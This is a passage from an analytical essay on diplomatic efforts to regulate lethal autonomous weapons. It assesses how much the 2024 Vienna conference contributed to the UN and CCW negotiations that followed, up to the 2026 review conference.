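Article 36's approach addresses part of this, because a treaty about what people do with a system does not have to list forbidden components or restrict AI in general. The ICRC's definition mentions no particular technology for the same reason. Checking compliance is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software is set to target tanks or people, and an army could change the software overnight.

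Human Rights Watch suggests that verification could help. The ICRC does not want verification to delay the bans, and points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions. That precedent is not reassuring, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, instead criticises the terms of the debate. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (Transformer, 2026), he argues that "ban or bust" thinking has led people to count only a binding treaty as success. In private, governments consider a wider range of options, and some think that a political declaration or guidance on existing law could change behaviour and prepare the ground for a later treaty. Others fear that a modest deal would prevent a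 stronger one.

The Future of Life Institute sides with the second group and says that opponents have repeatedly used new mandates in Geneva as a reason to keep talking. The lack of progress since the 2019 guiding principles supports its view. But Blanchard has a point about what counts as progress. Stop Killer Robots itself credits the Geneva talks with building broad agreement on the two-tier approach, though they have never produced a binding rule on these weapons.

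### Geneva or the General Assembly?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the conference that the CCW was "a dead end" because Russia and others could block any meaningful measure under its consensus rule. Aguirre wanted states to negotiate a treaty in the UN General Assembly instead. The institute also noted in its guide that 66 UN members do not belong to the CCW. Human Rights Watch argued that like-minded states working outside the CCW can produce strong treaties in 15 months or less. But Article 36 thought the CCW could still play an important role, as long as it was not the only forum.

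Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reported that most states at the conference shared Aguirre's view, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the best place for the discussion.

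The two lists make the split look neater than it was, because a state can want a treaty and still prefer to work within the CCW. The Future of Life Institute quotes Belgium as committed to continuing its efforts within the CCW, and it counts Türkiye among the supporters of a treaty. It counted 119 supporters, 10 opponents and 59 undeclared states, but these figures don't show how many of the 119 would negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The 119 include China, which backs negotiations only "if and when conditions are ripe".

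The United States defends the Geneva talks by arguing that every interested state can take part, that delegations bring military and technical experts, and that a separate process could produce conflicting rules. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, whose commentary VCDNP summarised, warned that moving ahead without the hesitant states could fatally damage the existing talks and produce a treaty with little effect. Hoppenbrouwers recommended a lenient binding treaty with stricter voluntary measures alongside it, but admitted that even this might not give the treaty's supporters what they wanted.

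The Future of Life Institute's own guide shows why this worry is serious. The five manufacturers it names are from the United States, China, Türkiye, Israel and Russia, and it lists three of those governments as opponents of a treaty. But judging by the draft articles, a treaty lenient enough for the United States to accept would probably drop the ban on targeting people, which is the part the campaigners care about most.

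The ICRC answers that a treaty can work even if some states don't join. Spoljaric said that recent humanitarian treaties had saved lives and influenced government policy and the defence industry, even where some states had not ratified them. The Future of Life Institute cites the 1997 landmine treaty, saying that the United States, Russia and China never joined but still adopted policies to limit the mines. Russia is a poor example, since its forces have laid anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The treaty has still made these mines unacceptable to most governments, but countries that feel threatened may be just as reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

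Spoljaric did not say in Vienna where the negotiations should take place. The ICRC (2026) later asked states to start negotiating a new protocol within the CCW.

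## What did Vienna achieve for a binding treaty?

The Vienna conference produced a single document, the Chair's Summary, which Alexander Kmentt read out at the close on 30 April 2024. Delegates had not negotiated it, so it did not bind the states present. Any influence would depend on what governments did with it afterwards, first in New York and then back in Geneva.

### The Chair's Summary

The Summary ends with a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". The word "binding" does not appear in the full text, which the Secretary-General reprinted in his 2024 report to the UN General Assembly. Austria left it out even when paraphrasing the 2023 joint UN and ICRC appeal for a "legally binding instrument". Austria probably still meant a binding instrument, since a legal instrument that prohibits weapons could hardly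 be voluntary, and it called for a binding one in its own submission a few weeks later. However, Austria named no forum for the negotiations, and it reported that the Secretary-General and the ICRC wanted a 2026 deadline and that "many states" supported it, without adopting the deadline.

The campaigners got most of what they wanted on human control. According to the Summary, people can judge whether an attack is legal only if they understand the weapon, the conditions it will meet and the likely results well enough. The Summary also states that if they cannot understand a weapon well enough or limit it to a specific context, it is beyond human control and they cannot use it lawfully. This is very close to Article 36's proposal, and Richard Moyes had argued much the same on the second panel. Austria credited the points to the panel discussions without naming any speakers, so it is not certain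 whose they were.

The campaigners got less on the targeting of people. Stop Killer Robots quoted the Summary as saying "Targeting people is a most pressing ethical issue". Article 36 misquoted this as "the most pressing ethical issue", which would rank it above all others. Neither version calls for a ban. Austria reported "strong convergence" on prohibiting weapons that are "ethically unacceptable" but did not say whether these include weapons that target people. In its own submission, Austria went further and sought a ban, but only on targeting that violates human dignity. That leaves room to argue that some targeting of people is acceptable, which the campaigners reject.

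Jaan Tallinn's main argument also changed in the Summary. He warned of genocide carried out with weapons that make no errors, and the Summary omits this warning. It mentions weapons that distinguish certain groups of people from others, but the danger it describes is that biased data could lead to "grievous error" against people who are already marginalised.

Austria invited states to associate themselves with the document. Twenty had done so when the Secretary-General's report was compiled, including Austria, Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Sri Lanka. By August 2024 there were 32, according to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. That is fewer than a quarter of the 144 states that came to Vienna.

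The figure is a poor measure of support for a treaty. Mexico and New Zealand had backed one in Vienna, and the Philippines and Sierra Leone had hosted regional meetings on the subject, but none of the four was among the first twenty. Some governments may have seen little point in signing up to another country's summary when they could send the UN their own views. Still, the low number made it harder for Austria to present the summary as the view of the conference.

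### How observers judged the conference

Stop Killer Robots wrote that the wide participation "clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" for legally binding rules, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that support for negotiations was reaching "unprecedented levels". But participation is weak evidence of consensus, because the United States and Russia also attended and neither wanted a treaty. Article 36 was more cautious, writing that over 110 states had already spoken in favour of a binding instrument and that Vienna had to be a starting point for new rules.

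Klare reported near-universal agreement that using autonomous weapons without persistent human control would be illegal and immoral. But the organisers said the conference had reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate them.

In *AI and autonomous weapons systems*, an article for the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld, Linney and Tang (2024) found "radically divergent views" about the form regulation might take. Governments disagreed about how much autonomy is too much, whether existing law is enough and which forum to use, and these questions cover most of what a treaty would have to settle. Linney and Tang want binding rules themselves, so they had no reason to exaggerate the disagreement. A government can agree that people must keep control over weapons and still reject any particular rule, because it can define "control" to fit the weapons it already has.

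The Geneva group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in Vienna that he wanted initiatives like theirs to "further boost and stimulate" the work in Geneva, as recorded in the Government of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*. Many campaigners, however, wanted the conference to help move the work away from Geneva.

A year later, Stop Killer Robots still praised the conference, but by then it was also crediting other states. In its *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), Marit Seyer of the Austrian campaign told a UN meeting that Vienna "stands out as a major moment". Seyer called Austria's leadership crucial but "equally" thanked the many other states that had developed national policies, organised regional meetings or built support for a treaty. Seyer called the leadership of Global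 South countries "especially significant".

### From Vienna to New York

The Summary reached the Secretary-General in time for his report. The UN received 91 replies to its consultation, 58 of them from states, groups of states and regional bodies. Automated Decision Research counted the Summary among those 58. Only 49 individual states replied, just under a third of the number that had voted to hold the consultation. The conference may have prompted some of them to reply, as Kmentt had hoped, but there is no way to tell how many would have done so anyway.

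The replies showed more support for a treaty than for the campaign's version of it, which would include a ban on weapons designed or used to target people. Automated Decision Research found that 35 of the 58 replies clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument and 47 supported some kind of prohibition or regulation, but only 12 mentioned the need for such a ban.

The replies also gave little support to Anthony Aguirre's proposal in Vienna to negotiate in the General Assembly. Twenty-seven of the 58 described the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum. In the Secretary-General's summary, "several States" favoured a new protocol to the CCW. The idea that the Assembly might begin negotiations appears there only as a view that "was expressed", a phrase UN drafters usually use when few states have made a point.

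In his conclusions, António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and described the targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that must not be crossed". That is stronger than anything in the Chair's Summary. He also urged the CCW's members to finish their work as soon as possible and suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the issues in the report.

The General Assembly took up the suggestion on 2 December 2024, when it adopted Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resulting consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025 and were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. States could also discuss subjects that the Geneva talks had mostly left out. Austria (2025) warned there that some actors might deliberately use autonomous weapons to blur responsibility and escape punishment. If so, the accountability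 gap that Human Rights Watch fears would give some governments a reason to buy the weapons.

The consultations were not a negotiation, and their organisers kept them linked to the expert group's work in Geneva. The group's chair, in den Bosch, briefed delegates on its progress in remarks published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Stop Killer Robots asked states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

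The next resolution was only slightly more ambitious. Its sponsors asked the CCW's members to complete their draft elements with a view to future negotiations, so the next step would again take place in Geneva. In the draft circulated by the United Nations, they praised the "substantial progress" made there. The First Committee approved the text in November 2025 with 156 votes in favour. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

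These votes do not show that support grew after Vienna. The First Committee approved the first resolution with 164 votes before Vienna, according to Ethik und Militär. Committee support was then 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The 152 votes that the first resolution received in December 2023 are not comparable with these figures because they were cast in the full Assembly. That was 12 fewer than the same text had received in committee a few weeks earlier, probably because some delegations missed the second vote.

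The texts also differed, so similar vote totals could hide some progress. Requesting a report, as the 2023 resolution did, commits a government to very little. Mentioning future negotiations, which most states accepted in 2025, commits it to rather more. But the campaign lost the vote of the United States, the most powerful country to side with it in 2023.

### The return to Geneva

While the Assembly was voting, the expert group was working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round of comments. Vienna played a small part in this work. In a record of the group's 2024 discussions, the United Nations cited the Vienna Chair's Summary in a footnote, next to the communiqué from the West African meeting in Freetown, and noted that a number of delegations wanted to negotiate a new protocol.

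In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations "within the CCW". A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states took that view. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the final number at 76, including 70 members of the convention. For the first time, the campaigners could name a majority of the CCW's members that were ready to negotiate. In 2021 Human Rights Watch could name only 40 countries that individually wanted new law.

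The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. States agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law, and on restrictions for weapons that cannot comply. To get there, they gave up several provisions that had wide support. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for these changes:

- The text no longer covers the design and development of weapons.
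- It refers only to international humanitarian law, where it had referred to all international law.
- It does not mention ethical considerations.
- It does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

Much of this had been central in Vienna. Austria had featured human rights law and ethics prominently in the Summary and tied lawful use to whether people can understand a weapon and predict what it will do. The references to explainability would have given critics specific wording to cite if a drone's operator could not explain why it chose a target. Without them, critics have to argue from the general requirement of human control, which governments interpret differently. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations.

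Shortly before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Seven states proposed a mandate to negotiate. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its highest count yet in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 included states that were merely open to a binding protocol, so some of the increase from 76 in September probably came from a looser definition of support.

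The majority could not prevail because the conference decided by consensus. According to Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026), it was due to end on Friday 20 November, but states reached agreement only on the Saturday. They gave themselves until 2028 to draw up an instrument and left its legal form undecided. Stanciuc singled out Russia for blocking formal negotiations, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also described the United States and Russia as reluctant, although most states favoured a binding agreement.

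Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had both asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the result fell short of that. It also meant that states would miss the 2026 deadline. Positions had shifted somewhat since 2021, when several delegations objected even to the word "instrument". After five years the objectors had accepted that word, but not "binding". They can still use the consensus rule in 2028 to insist on a political declaration.

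### How much was Vienna's doing?

Most of the process that followed the Vienna conference was already in place before it began. The request for the Secretary-General's report and the expert group's mandate both dated from late 2023, and many states already supported the two-tier approach. Article 36 counted more than 110 states in favor of a treaty at the time of the conference, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 120 a year later. Even if the conference won over every new supporter, they were far fewer than the states that already backed a treaty.

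The Vienna conference's clearest contribution was wider participation. It drew more states than the CCW had members, and it gave the UN report a document that 32 states eventually supported. The New York consultations continued this wider discussion, but the Secretary-General could have proposed them without Vienna. Regional meetings had also been bringing in new countries since early 2023.

Some of Vienna's language also spread to a pledge that states and national societies could sign at the 34th Red Cross and Red Crescent conference in 2024. The pledge repeated the Summary's commitment almost word for word and added the explicit demand for meaningful human control that campaigners wanted. But it measures progress by the meetings that signatories attend or organise and the initiatives they launch or support, so a government could keep the pledge for years without negotiating anything.

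The growing number of states ready to negotiate in Geneva is harder to link to Vienna. Brazil's group first spoke almost a year and a half after the conference, and its statement was about the rolling text. That draft and an approaching deadline explain the timing better. These states also wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, whereas Klare had reported that most participants in Vienna seemed to favour abandoning it.

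Austria had shown ten years earlier that a conference of this kind can lead to a treaty. In December 2014 it hosted a meeting in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and issued a national pledge to seek a legal ban, which 127 states later endorsed. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations, and states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following year. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. After the 2024 conference, Austria and its partners repeatedly brought resolutions to the Assembly, but did not ask it to open negotiations. This approach kept the military powers in the Geneva talks, where they had a veto.
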